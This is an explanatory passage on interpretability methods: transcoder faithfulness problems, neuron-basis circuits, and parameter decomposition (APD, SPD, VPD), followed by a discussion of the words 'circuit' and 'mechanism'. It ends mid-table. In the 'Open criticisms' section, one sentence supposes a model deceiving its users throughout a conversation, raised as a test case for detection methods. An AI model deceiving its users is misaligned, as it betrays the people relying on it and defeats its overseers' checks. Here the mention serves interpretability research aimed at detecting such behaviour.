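### Shorter paths and skipped steps

A latent that writes to many layers can shorten a graph considerably. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with latents in layer 1. Such chains are common because the residual stream often grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying a feature for it to remain detectable.

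But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two kinds reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the exchange happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph gives the wrong causal account.

Even a transcoder for a single layer can learn the wrong mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes a network that computes the absolute value of each entry of its input as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder normally learns these two terms. When one input with three nonzero entries made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder also learned a latent for that input alone, although the network processes it like any other. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because one active latent can replace three.

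Olah calls the result very preliminary. He could largely fix it by also training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes describing how each output responds to each input.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, shows a more specific problem with latents that write to several layers. A forum post of the same title gives the details. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them.

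The cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever using a latent in the second. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, with one latent for each of the four inputs that make the expression true. A latent for one of these inputs could compute, for example,

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

This feature is 1 if a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. It can write directly to the second layer's output without computing either XOR separately. But blocking the first layer's results from reaching the second breaks the original network, while the lookup table still gives the right answer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network learned both steps.

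The researchers blame the sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty depends on the length of a latent's concatenated decoder vectors, not on the sum of their lengths as in the 2024 crosscoder. Letting an active latent write to more layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new latents there. The researchers suggest using the sum instead, but hadn't trained a transcoder that way. A commenter who had tried it on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how active latents were spread over the layers, so the penalty may not be the whole explanation.

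The evidence from language models is important because a toy network with 16 possible inputs is unusually easy to replace with a lookup table. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in layer 0 as in later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In the cross-layer graphs for Gemma 2 2B, almost all of the contribution to the top prediction came from latents in layers 0 and 1. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution accumulated steadily with depth.

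The two methods can also give different explanations of the same output. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence, Gemma predicts "sell". The per-layer graph includes latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which help produce the word. These latents weren't specific to the licence, since they were also active at the expected places in 11 of 20 other prompts with such lists and in none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling". The cross-layer graph has no such latents and makes the prediction look like pure memorisation.

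This suggests that the cross-layer graph omits something the model uses, but the researchers concede that they don't know the true circuit and that the intermediate step may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. Results from Ameisen and colleagues give some reason for caution about the per-layer version. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders predicted the direction of changes in the original model about equally well, but errors accumulated slightly faster in the largest per-layer ones.

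### Circuits made of the model's own neurons

A more direct way to avoid an unfaithful dictionary is to build circuits from neurons instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too soon, partly because they had compared latents with the wrong quantity, the coordinates of an MLP layer's output after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the activations of the neurons themselves, which have a privileged basis.

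One study repeated the subject–verb agreement tests from *Sparse Feature Circuits* on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but somewhat larger than circuits of latents.

A different scoring method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. For a given input, it replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one. Llama's activation function, for instance, multiplies a number x by a factor that depends on x, and RelP holds that factor fixed. A neuron's score is the difference in its activation between the two prompts, multiplied by the slope of the metric in this simplified model. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for Arora and colleagues' version of integrated gradients. They used the simplified model only to compute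 the scores and tested the circuits in the original model. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly matching latents trained on the MLP outputs.

The edges were less sparse. Exceeding 80% faithfulness required about 100,000 edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. A circuit with few nodes can therefore still be far too complicated to read.

These experiments compare neurons with sparse autoencoders, not with cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but their comparison used only neurons whose activations exceeded a threshold. Arora and colleagues object that the obvious comparison, running the same tracing algorithm on all the neurons, is missing.

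*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives another reason to consider neurons as units of analysis. In the late layers of three Gemma 3 models, the Jacobians of per-layer transcoders had a cosine similarity to the original MLPs' Jacobians that was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a sparse set of neurons. Latents that closely resemble single neurons accounted for almost all of the transcoders' match.

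To test whether neuron circuits are interpretable, Arora and colleagues returned to the question about Dallas, using the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched those that Anthropic's researchers had found in a different model with a cross-layer transcoder. Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's answer in five of the six cases, and suppressing "Texas" made the model name another state's capital. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

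The 23 neurons are a hand-picked tenth of the circuit. Their labels come from automatically generated descriptions, and some fit only loosely. For example, the "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un".

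## Mechanisms as parts of the weights

Neurons, attention heads and latents take values that change with the input, and a circuit built from them describes how some of those values affect others. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, which stay the same for every input. It splits them into a sum of parts, each of which should do one specific job. In this method, such a part is called a mechanism.

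Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). They write all the weights of a network as one long vector θ. A parameter component is another vector of the same length, with a number (often zero) for every weight in the network, and the parameter components have to add up to the original:

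θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may belong to many neurons in several layers, but Braun and colleagues contend that a single vector in weight space implements the fact. Changing the weights along this vector changes the output when the network uses the fact, while subtracting the vector from the weights should make no difference on all other inputs.

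A mechanism isn't defined in terms of neurons, heads or layers, so it can span any of them. Braun and colleagues say parameter components can also be seen as circuits, because each transforms activations in a way that serves some function. But a parameter component is a single object, and defining it doesn't require choosing nodes and edges.

### Three losses

A vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so APD needs a criterion for choosing one. Braun and colleagues appeal to the principle that the best description is the shortest. A list of what every neuron does would describe a network accurately, but it would be needlessly long and its entries would be polysemantic. They look for parameter components with three properties: the components add up to the network's weights, only a few are needed for each input, and each one is simple. APD has a training loss for each property.

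The faithfulness loss is the mean squared error between θ and the sum of the parameter components. The minimality loss takes three steps:

1. Run the original network on some inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each parameter component contributes to the output.
2. Add up only the components with the highest estimates to get a reduced set of weights. The researchers choose in advance how many to keep for each batch of inputs.
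3. Run the network again with the reduced weights, and train the components to bring its output closer to the original output.

In some experiments, the second run was also trained to match some of the original hidden activations, because the components could otherwise learn to produce the right output by a different computation.

The simplicity loss penalises rank, the number of independent directions a matrix reads from. A rank-one matrix reads one direction and writes along one direction. Rank is hard to train on because it only takes whole values. APD therefore uses the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its directions. The loss raises them to a power below 1 and adds them up. With a power of 0.5, one singular value of 4 adds 2 to the loss, while two singular values of 2 add about 2.8. Training therefore tends to concentrate each parameter component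 in as few directions as possible.

### The superposition model, one column at a time

The toy model of superposition shows what the three losses should find. Take the earlier example of three colours stored in two dimensions. The network computes ReLU(WᵀWx), ignoring the offset, where x lists how strongly each colour is present. Each column of W is one colour's direction, and each mechanism keeps one column and sets the others to zero:

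| | Red column | Green column | Blue column |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| P₁ | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| P₂ | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 0) |
| P₃ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The three matrices add up to W, and each has rank one. If only red is present, the full matrix outputs (1, 0, 0), as in the earlier example. P₁ alone gives the same output, so this input needs only one mechanism. If red and green are both present, P₁ + P₂ outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0). The full network gives the same imperfect answer, which a decomposition should reproduce.

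Splitting W into its two rows also gives rank-one matrices that add up to W, and there are only two. But recovering green then requires both, because the second row alone recovers it at a strength of 0.76 instead of 1. Splitting W by columns is better on minimality, since recovering each colour requires only one part. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition can't find the column split, because they produce at most as many parts as the rank of the matrix, which is two here.

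Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks that store 5 features in 2 dimensions and 40 features in 10. They compared each column of W with the closest column among the parameter components. The directions nearly matched, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 for the smaller network and 0.996 for the larger. The components' columns were too short, averaging 0.89 and 0.94 of the original lengths. They suspect this is because the simplicity loss conflicts with the minimality loss. Training was also brittle in the smaller network, and they had to change how they calculated the gradient estimates to make it work.

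### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

The second toy network performs computations instead of only storing values. It has 100 inputs, a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions and a single MLP layer with 50 neurons. For each input xᵢ it should output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), so its 50 neurons have to compute 100 ReLU functions. The trained network spreads each function over several neurons, and each neuron helps compute several functions. This works better than giving 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignoring the rest. Braun and colleagues call this "compressed computation" because they weren't sure that it depends on sparse inputs the way superposition does.

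A diagram of this network with neurons as nodes would be hard to read. APD started with 130 parameter components, since some could stop being used during training, and found one for each of the 100 functions. Each component used roughly the same neurons, in roughly the same proportions, as the original network uses for that function. To check that the components were separate, the researchers disabled half of them at random. The output barely changed if the components for the active inputs were left on, and became much worse otherwise. There were exceptions, because some components also contained part of a second function.

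They then split the 50 neurons evenly between two MLP layers and trained a new network on the same task. The parameter components now used neurons in both layers, so a single component covered a computation shared by the two layers. Crosscoders were meant to capture this kind of joint computation, but APD finds it in the weights rather than in the layers' outputs. The results were less clean than with one layer, and more components contained two functions instead of one.

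### Faithful to the weights or to the behaviour

Braun and colleagues distinguish their parameter faithfulness from the behavioural faithfulness that Wang and colleagues measured for their indirect-object circuit. Parameter faithfulness is stricter because it compares weights instead of outputs, and different weights can produce the same behaviour.

For example, a network that computes 2 × ReLU(x) gives the same output for every x as one that computes 1 × ReLU(2x), but their input and output weights are (1, 2) and (2, 1) respectively. Parameter components that add up to (2, 1) are therefore behaviourally faithful to the first network but not parameter-faithful to it. Components that are parameter-faithful are always behaviourally faithful when all of them are switched on, because they add up to the original weights.

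Parameter faithfulness is easy to achieve alone, since one could pick vectors at random and add a last one to make up the difference from the network's weights. It also doesn't establish that the few parameter components selected for a given input are enough to produce the output, which is a question about behaviour. It is useful because it restricts how the other two criteria can be met. A transcoder can replace a two-step computation with a lookup table that appears nowhere in the network, whereas parameter components have to account for the network's actual weights.

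### Features as whatever activates a mechanism

Braun and colleagues define a network's features as the properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms. They offer this definition as a solution to the problems with the three that Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered in 2022. "Cat plus car" wouldn't be a feature, because a mechanism for it would need the machinery to detect both things and would be active more often than a mechanism for either one alone. The definition doesn't require humans to understand the property, and it isn't circular, because it doesn't refer to what some larger network would do.

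The definition reverses the usual order, in which researchers first find features and then look for the circuits that connect them. Any uncertainty about what the mechanisms are therefore makes the features uncertain too. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, point out that the three desired properties can conflict, so researchers have to decide how much to prioritize each. Different priorities could yield different mechanisms, and therefore different features.

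Another consequence is that when a layer applies the same linear map to every input, that map is a single mechanism, however many properties the vectors passing through it represent. Braun and colleagues accept this and suggest thinking of parameter components as "steps in the neural network's algorithm" rather than as representations of the input.

They use the same example to argue that parameter decomposition shouldn't suffer from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a broad latent into narrower ones. A transcoder trained on a linear map can keep adding latents, each for a smaller set of inputs, and become sparser each time. The number of parameter components can't grow as freely because the components have to sum to the weights.

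For example, a layer that copies a two-dimensional vector unchanged can be split into two rank-one matrices, one for each coordinate. It can also be split into four, for the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), where each matrix copies only the part of the input that lies along its own direction. At full strength, the four together would double every input, so each has to work at half strength. For the input (1, 0), the matching matrix outputs only (0.5, 0), and the two diagonal ones have to supply the rest. This input now needs three matrices instead of one, so splitting the layer into four makes the description longer.

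The condition on the sum doesn't prevent splitting by itself. The four matrices could still work at full strength if a fifth component subtracted the input once, which would make the total correct. If a method then switched off everything except the matching matrix, each of the four inputs would need only one component, and splitting would again have an advantage. To prevent this, the method must also identify the fifth component as important. APD relies on gradient estimates for this, and its successors replaced that part of the method.

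### What APD could not do

Braun and colleagues describe APD as suitable only for toy models. Every parameter component is as large as the whole network, so a thousand components for a network with a million weights contain a billion numbers. The results depend heavily on settings that researchers must tune, especially the number of components to keep. APD's gradient estimates, like those of attribution patching, also miss effects where a function levels off, for example when an attention head already puts almost all its attention on one token.

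Another limitation of APD is that its simplicity loss favours single-layer components, although mechanisms are meant to be independent of layers. The loss adds up the ranks of a component's matrices, and each matrix belongs to a layer. An MLP layer has one matrix that reads from the stream and one that writes to it, so a function that one layer computes could have a total rank of 2. If two layers share the function, the total is 4, although the computation is essentially the same. APD did find components that span two layers, but Braun and colleagues admit that these may be harder to detect, and they would prefer a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on how the network is divided into layers.

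### Random ablations and a corrected answer

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, reduces the computation needed by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns. A full parameter component is a group of subcomponents, possibly from several layers, that tend to be active together. *Brain dump on parameter decompositions* notes that the name "subcomponent" is confusing because it suggests that the component is the weight matrix.

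SPD also drops the gradient estimates and the fixed number of active components. Bushnaq and colleagues train a small network for each subcomponent to predict its causal importance g on the current input, a number between 0 and 1. They then multiply the subcomponent by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is drawn evenly from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, it can end up anywhere between fully off and fully on, and if g is 0.95, it can lose at most 5% of its strength. Training requires the masked network to give the original output, and it also penalises every g above zero. A subcomponent can therefore get a low importance only if the output survives when it is removed completely or partly, in combination with others.

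This closes the loophole in the copying example. If the component that subtracts the input has an importance of 0, some runs will leave it on at half strength. With the other unneeded matrices off, the output for (1, 0) drops to (0.5, 0), so training has to mark the component as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the APD experiments with SPD. The shrinkage disappeared, and average lengths in the two superposition models were 0.99 and 1.01 times the original. They also tested feature splitting by inserting an identity matrix, which copies its input, into the middle of these models. In the smaller model, SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix but used only five for W and two for the identity matrix. APD failed on this network.

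On the network with 100 functions, SPD and APD both divided the MLP layer's input matrix into 100 parts, one for each function, but they divided the output matrix differently. APD again produced one part per function, while SPD produced 50 subcomponents that are all active together. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these as a single mechanism that writes the neurons' values back to the residual stream. They believe APD's result was wrong because the number of active components was badly chosen. They are probably right, since SPD's subcomponents match the neurons' contributions more closely and mix fewer functions. But the network was chosen because its mechanisms were supposedly known, and they concede that they were originally unsure about the output matrix. If the right decomposition was debatable for a network with 50 neurons, we shouldn't expect to recognise it by eye in a language model.

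The strength of the penalty on importance also matters. Several subcomponents shared each function when it was too low, and the output matrix split into roughly one part per function when it was too high, much as in APD. The researchers' later forum post, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, attributes this to a function that allowed negative importances.

SPD also handled computations shared by two MLP layers and by three, with 102 functions on 51 neurons in the three-layer case, although the results varied with the random starting point. This is weaker evidence for cross-layer mechanisms than it may seem, because each subcomponent lies in one layer and the researchers grouped them by hand, using their knowledge of which function each belonged to. The penalty on importance still favours placing a function in a single layer, since a function shared by two layers needs an important subcomponent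 in both.

### Adversarial ablations in a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied parameter decomposition to a whole language model for the first time. The model is a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, far smaller than any commercial chatbot. They call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, because the abbreviation APD was already in use.

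The main change in VPD is how it chooses the masks. Random masks are unlikely to include the few combinations that do the most damage, so VPD also searches for those combinations. It uses gradients to adjust the strengths of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents so that the output is as wrong as possible, then trains the decomposition to withstand these attacks.

The Goodfire team use an extreme case to explain why a test should remove unimportant components in different combinations. One could invent a separate component for every training input, each giving the right output on its own, and mark all the others as unimportant for that input. The result would be a giant lookup table unrelated to the network's own computation. Removing all the unimportant components at once would not reveal this, because the remaining component would still give the right output. Trying different combinations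 would, because leaving several of the other components on would ruin the output.

The method also changed in several smaller ways. Each matrix has a remainder term, so the parts add up exactly to the weights. Another penalty discourages subcomponents from being active too often, because two unrelated mechanisms that write along the same direction can merge into a single rank-one matrix. A transformer that takes the activations of every layer as input now predicts the importances.

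VPD split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which only about 10,000 were ever noticeably important. An average token position used 205. To test how well the subcomponents reproduce the model, the team measured the loss without the remainder terms. They then used the original model's training history to find the share of training compute at which it had reached the same loss.

| Strength of the subcomponents | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
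|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.99 means the model performs about as well as it did early in its training. The only similar figure the team found was 10%, for a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, but the two models are too different for a close comparison.

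The decomposition is only partly robust to adversarial masks. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal. The researchers expect to improve on this, but they don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference that play no role in normal use. They don't have a satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

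### Comparison with transcoders

For the same number of active units, VPD increased the model's loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did. This comparison favours VPD because VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on the output of each layer. When the researchers trained all the methods on the same objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although its results depended less on the choice of objective.

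They also tested coherence by asking a language model to pick out the one text that didn't belong among others that activate the same unit. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents, provided that the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

The result on feature splitting is more distinctive. VPD used about the same number of subcomponents when trained with anywhere from half to four times the usual number, whereas the transcoders used more latents when their dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 32,000 entries. This supports the argument from 2025, but the evidence so far comes mainly from small models and from the researchers who made the argument.

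### Attention across heads, and a graph for "her"

Subcomponents of attention matrices usually span several heads. In layer 1 of the model, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and most researchers would call it a previous-token head. VPD traces this behaviour to a pair of subcomponents, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, both active on more than 96% of tokens. The pair raises attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention, while removing others had little effect. The same query subcomponent also works with a different key subcomponent to direct attention to punctuation and line breaks. Naming the head as the mechanism would therefore leave out part of the previous-token mechanism and include part of another.

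The team also drew attribution graphs with subcomponents as nodes. One example is for the model's prediction of "her" after "The princess lost", which has a probability of 0.586. One method for finding the graph keeps as few subcomponents as possible while the prediction stays good with all the others removed. The other method also requires the prediction to stay good under random and adversarial masks on the subcomponents outside the graph.

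| | Nodes | Probability of "her" with the nodes scaled by importance | Probability under adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial masks | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| With adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Four of the six nodes carry the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and raise the scores of pronouns. Together, the six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they give the word a higher probability than the full model does, which suggests that the graph omits pathways that favour other words. The researchers conclude that the six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer but don't explain how the model arrives at it.

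The researchers suspect the same problem in most published methods that look for a small sufficient set of nodes, though they tested only their own graphs. Wang and colleagues had already addressed a similar worry with their completeness criterion, which involves removing parts of a circuit and comparing it with the model. The adversarial test is much harsher, and some of the combinations it finds may never arise when the model runs normally. The 150-node graph isn't fully robust either, and the researchers interpreted only its strongest pathways.

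These graphs, like the attribution graphs made from transcoders, each hold for only one prompt. One can't calculate the model's output from such a graph, because its edges give the strength of an influence but not the function that produces it.

Parameter components can be edited directly, since they are part of the weights. The team chose a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and changed the direction it writes along, so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", for a surprised face. The edit worked with fairly limited side effects, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did better by every measure they used. They also admit that they picked a favourable case.

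### Open criticisms

A commenter on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the forum post that announced VPD, objected that the method depends on each mechanism mattering for only a small share of tokens, while the most important circuits may be useful on almost all of them. If a model were deceiving its users, for example, the computation behind the deception could be active throughout a conversation. The reply pointed to the previous-token pair, which VPD found even though the model uses it on nearly every token. But the reply conceded that VPD would struggle to separate several mechanisms in one layer if all were active at every position, and that it can't separate mechanisms that are always active together.

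The method for combining subcomponents into full mechanisms also remains weak. The Goodfire team developed an algorithm for grouping subcomponents but rarely used it, because most subcomponents were interpretable without it. The algorithm groups only subcomponents that are important at the same token position. The query and key parts of an induction head may never be important at the same position, so the algorithm could fail to group the parts of the best-known circuit in transformers. The team also lacks a general measure of how simple a computation is, and describes rank and frequency of use as stand-ins for one.

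Another obstacle to using the method on large models is the compute it requires. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey propose decomposing only the parts of the weights that process chosen inputs, which can range from a single prompt to a large subtask. One large component handles everything else. They report that this recovers reproducible circuits in small language models, including a submodel that handles only CSS, the language for styling web pages. However, a researcher has to choose the inputs first, as in the search for a component circuit.

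## Why some researchers say "mechanism" instead of "circuit"

In 2025, Braun and colleagues published a forum post announcing APD, their method for splitting a network's weights into parts. The post describes the usual approach as decomposing activations into features and connecting those features into circuits, "which we have started calling 'mechanisms'". A footnote explains that "circuit" suggests a structure with many moving parts, but a part of the network's algorithm can be as small as "a single isolated logic gate or query-key lookup".

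One commenter thought the renaming was "the right call". Before reading the post, the commenter had thought "circuit" meant only "cross-layer features".

This is one reader's report of a past misunderstanding, and no other documented case is known. Published definitions don't contain the restriction. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a paper on the field's vocabulary, describes circuits as groups of components that form a sub-network and closely reproduce the full model's performance on a narrow task, with no condition on layers. The closest thing in print is the 2020 glossary by Olah and colleagues, in which edges always run from one layer to the next but each node belongs to a single layer.

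The comment is also ambiguous. It could refer to single features that extend over several layers or, more loosely, to any structure that links features in different layers. Either way, the commenter's problem differs from the one in the footnote, which concerns the number of parts. A structure can have many parts in one layer, such as ten heads working in parallel, or just two parts in different layers, such as a neuron in layer 2 that feeds a neuron in layer 9. So the comment is evidence that "circuit" misled someone, but not in the way Braun and colleagues feared.

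### Four claims behind the renaming

The footnote is one sentence long, but the case for renaming needs four claims:

- Some parts of a network's algorithm are very small.
- One word should cover the small parts as well as the large ones.
- "Circuit" suggests something with many parts.
- "Mechanism" doesn't suggest this.

Some parts are very small, at least in the examples behind the footnote, which are theoretical constructions from work on computation in superposition. The designer of a network knows where each gate begins and ends. These boundaries are harder to find in a trained model, although the later decomposition of a small language model revealed something close to a lookup, a pair of weight parts that directs attention to recent tokens.

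Even the smallest examples have some internal structure. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) is an AND gate for two features that take the values 0 or 1. As a graph of features, it has three nodes and two edges. A query-key lookup needs a query, a key and a comparison between them.

Some researchers say "mechanism" because the word can cover parts of any size. This is convenient for a method like APD, where the size of the parts isn't known in advance. Researchers could instead keep "circuit" for combinations and call the pieces "gates" or "lookups", much as chemists have separate words for molecules and atoms.

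A circuit doesn't need many parts, though the word suggests them. A battery, a switch and a lamp make a circuit, and engineers also call a single logic gate a circuit because they build it from a handful of transistors. In interpretability, the footnote's example, the query-key lookup of a single attention head, has been called a "QK circuit" since 2021. Barez and colleagues still give QK circuits as one of their two examples of circuits, alongside the induction-head pair.

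This shows that the established meaning of "circuit" includes small structures, but the footnote only makes a claim about how the word sounds to a newcomer. Testing that claim would take evidence about readers, and the only evidence so far is the one comment, which is about layers.

**The claim that "mechanism" is free of the problem** is the weakest of the four. In everyday English, "mechanism" suggests moving parts, like those of a clock or lock, more than "circuit" does. The word also already has a technical meaning in machine learning, where an "attention mechanism" is a type of layer.

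Braun and colleagues still use the word "circuit" themselves. They twice write "circuits (or 'mechanisms')" for the structures that other researchers build from features, treating the words as synonyms. They also say that APD's own parameter components can be thought of as circuits, and their summary lists "identifying minimal circuits in superposition" among the problems that the method might solve.

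### A vector in weight space is not a graph

The paper contains a better reason for a separate word than the one in the footnote. Braun and colleagues locate mechanisms in the space of the network's weights. Training builds the algorithm into the weight vector step by step, so they find it natural to look for the algorithm's parts there.

They want this space to range from the zero vector, which does nothing and which they call a "null mechanism", to the full weight vector, which does everything the network does. Individual mechanisms should lie between the two. They suggest this could mean that a mechanism should be shorter than the full vector and have a positive cosine similarity with it.

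Suppose a network has just two weights, θ = (3, 4), with length 5.

| Candidate | Length | Cosine similarity with θ | In between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0.6 | yes |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 0.8 | yes |
| (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.99 | yes |
| (−3, 0) | 3 | −0.6 | no |

The test rules out very little, since (1, 1) passes as easily as the rest, so APD has to use its losses to choose among them. But the test does show how different this object is from a circuit. A vector in weight space has a length and can be added to other vectors to recover the whole network. A circuit is a subgraph, so it has neither property, and it consists of nodes and edges, which the vector lacks.

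Braun and colleagues use a neutral name, "parameter components", for the vectors that their method finds. The forum post describes a parameter component as a vector that is "supposed to correspond to a specific mechanism". So the mechanism is something in the network, and the parameter component is a candidate for it, just as a latent is a candidate for a feature. This distinction is useful whatever one thinks about moving parts.

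The word "mechanism" doesn't make the distinction by itself. In a later online discussion, a researcher took a paragraph that presents mechanisms as the fundamental units of neural networks, replaced "parameter decomposition" with "activation decomposition", and defined mechanisms as circuits of decomposed activations. The paragraph still made sense. The researcher attributed this to sloppy, though perhaps excusable, use of words like "feature", "representation" and "circuit". The reply was that parameter decomposition resembles earlier work because it is meant to fix that work's problems, and that it would probably make such words less confusing.

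The substitution is a fair objection to the word "mechanism", though not to the method. APD's mechanisms differ from circuits of activations in that they must add up to the network's weights, and a reader can't guess this requirement from the word.

### What philosophers of science mean by "mechanism"

Philosophers have spent decades trying to define mechanisms, mostly with biology in mind. The best-known attempt, *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), defines them as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end condition.

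One of their examples is how one nerve cell signals to another. The first cell releases molecules, which diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and so change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, while diffusing and binding are activities. The mechanism is the whole organised sequence, and a single binding is one activity within it.

By analogy, a query and a key are entities, and comparing them is an activity. A single query-key lookup would then be a step in a mechanism, such as the one that completes a repeated phrase. On this definition, the lookup, which the footnote gives as an example of something too small to be a circuit, is also too small to be a mechanism.

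One could still treat a lookup as a mechanism by counting its matrices as parts, just as a chemist could treat binding as a small mechanism because it depends on the shapes and charges of the two molecules. But counting the matrices as parts also gives the lookup enough parts to be a circuit.

Later definitions don't support the renaming either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) quotes five definitions from 1996 to 2005, then gives a "minimal" one that many philosophers now accept. The minimal definition drops the requirements that a mechanism serve a function and that it work regularly, so a mechanism may work only once. But a mechanism must still consist of multiple parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for some phenomenon.

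The phenomenon sets the boundaries of the mechanism, which consists of whatever is relevant to that phenomenon. The component circuit for the indirect-object task fits this definition well, since Wang and colleagues started from a phenomenon, the choice of "Mary" over "John", and looked for what it depends on. APD starts from the weights rather than from a particular phenomenon. One can supply a phenomenon afterwards, such as the change in the output when a parameter component is removed, but in this respect a set of attention heads is still closer to a philosopher's mechanism than a parameter component is.

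The same entry separates mechanisms from aggregates, whose properties are simple sums of the properties of their parts. Three heads form an aggregate if each adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" and none affects the others. Together they add 3, and removing one leaves 2. The induction pair, by contrast, is organised, because the later head finds its target only if the earlier head has marked it. Removing the earlier head can therefore reduce a total effect of 2 to 0, even if each head seems to contribute 1.

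Machamer and colleagues also object to describing a mechanism only by its parts, inputs, outputs and changes of state. In a diagram of A → B → C, the explanation is in the arrows, and each arrow stands for an activity that someone should be able to name. By this standard, much of what activation patching finds is incomplete. If we know only that removing a head lowers the score by 2, we know the entity and the effect, but not what the head does to produce that effect.

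Biologists' experience suggests that switching to "mechanism" wouldn't end the confusion. Machamer and colleagues found the word in 597 titles and abstracts in *Nature* and its sister journals from 1992 to 1997, but thought that nobody had adequately analysed what it meant. Almost two decades later, Hunt, Erdemir and colleagues (2018), in *The Spectrum of Mechanism-oriented Models for Explanations of Biological Phenomena*, complained that "mechanistic model" had several meanings across biology and that "mechanism" was often just as ambiguous. They described seven types of model and gave each its own name, rather than proposing another general word.

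### A mechanism as a function that sets one variable

Research on causality has a much narrower sense of "mechanism", and it suits small parts better than any other. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) define a causal model as a set of variables together with one mechanism for each. The mechanism for a variable X is a function

F_X: values of all variables → value of X

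In practice, the function usually depends on only a few variables. If a neuron n computes ReLU(a + b − 1), its mechanism is

F_n(a, b) = ReLU(a + b − 1)

A single logic gate is therefore a mechanism, and so is the function that turns a query and a key into an attention score. The functions determine the graph, which has an arrow from a to n if changing a alone can change the value of F_n.

Ablation also has an exact meaning here. Setting n to zero replaces F_n with a function that always returns 0. Geiger and colleagues call this a hard intervention, and they use "soft intervention" for replacing F_n with a function that isn't constant.

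Both kinds discard the old mechanism, which causes problems when a feature is spread over several neurons. Suppose a feature lies along (0.6, 0.8) in the space of two neurons, and a researcher wants to remove only that feature.

| Original values of the neurons | Strength of the feature | Values after removing it |
|---|---|---|
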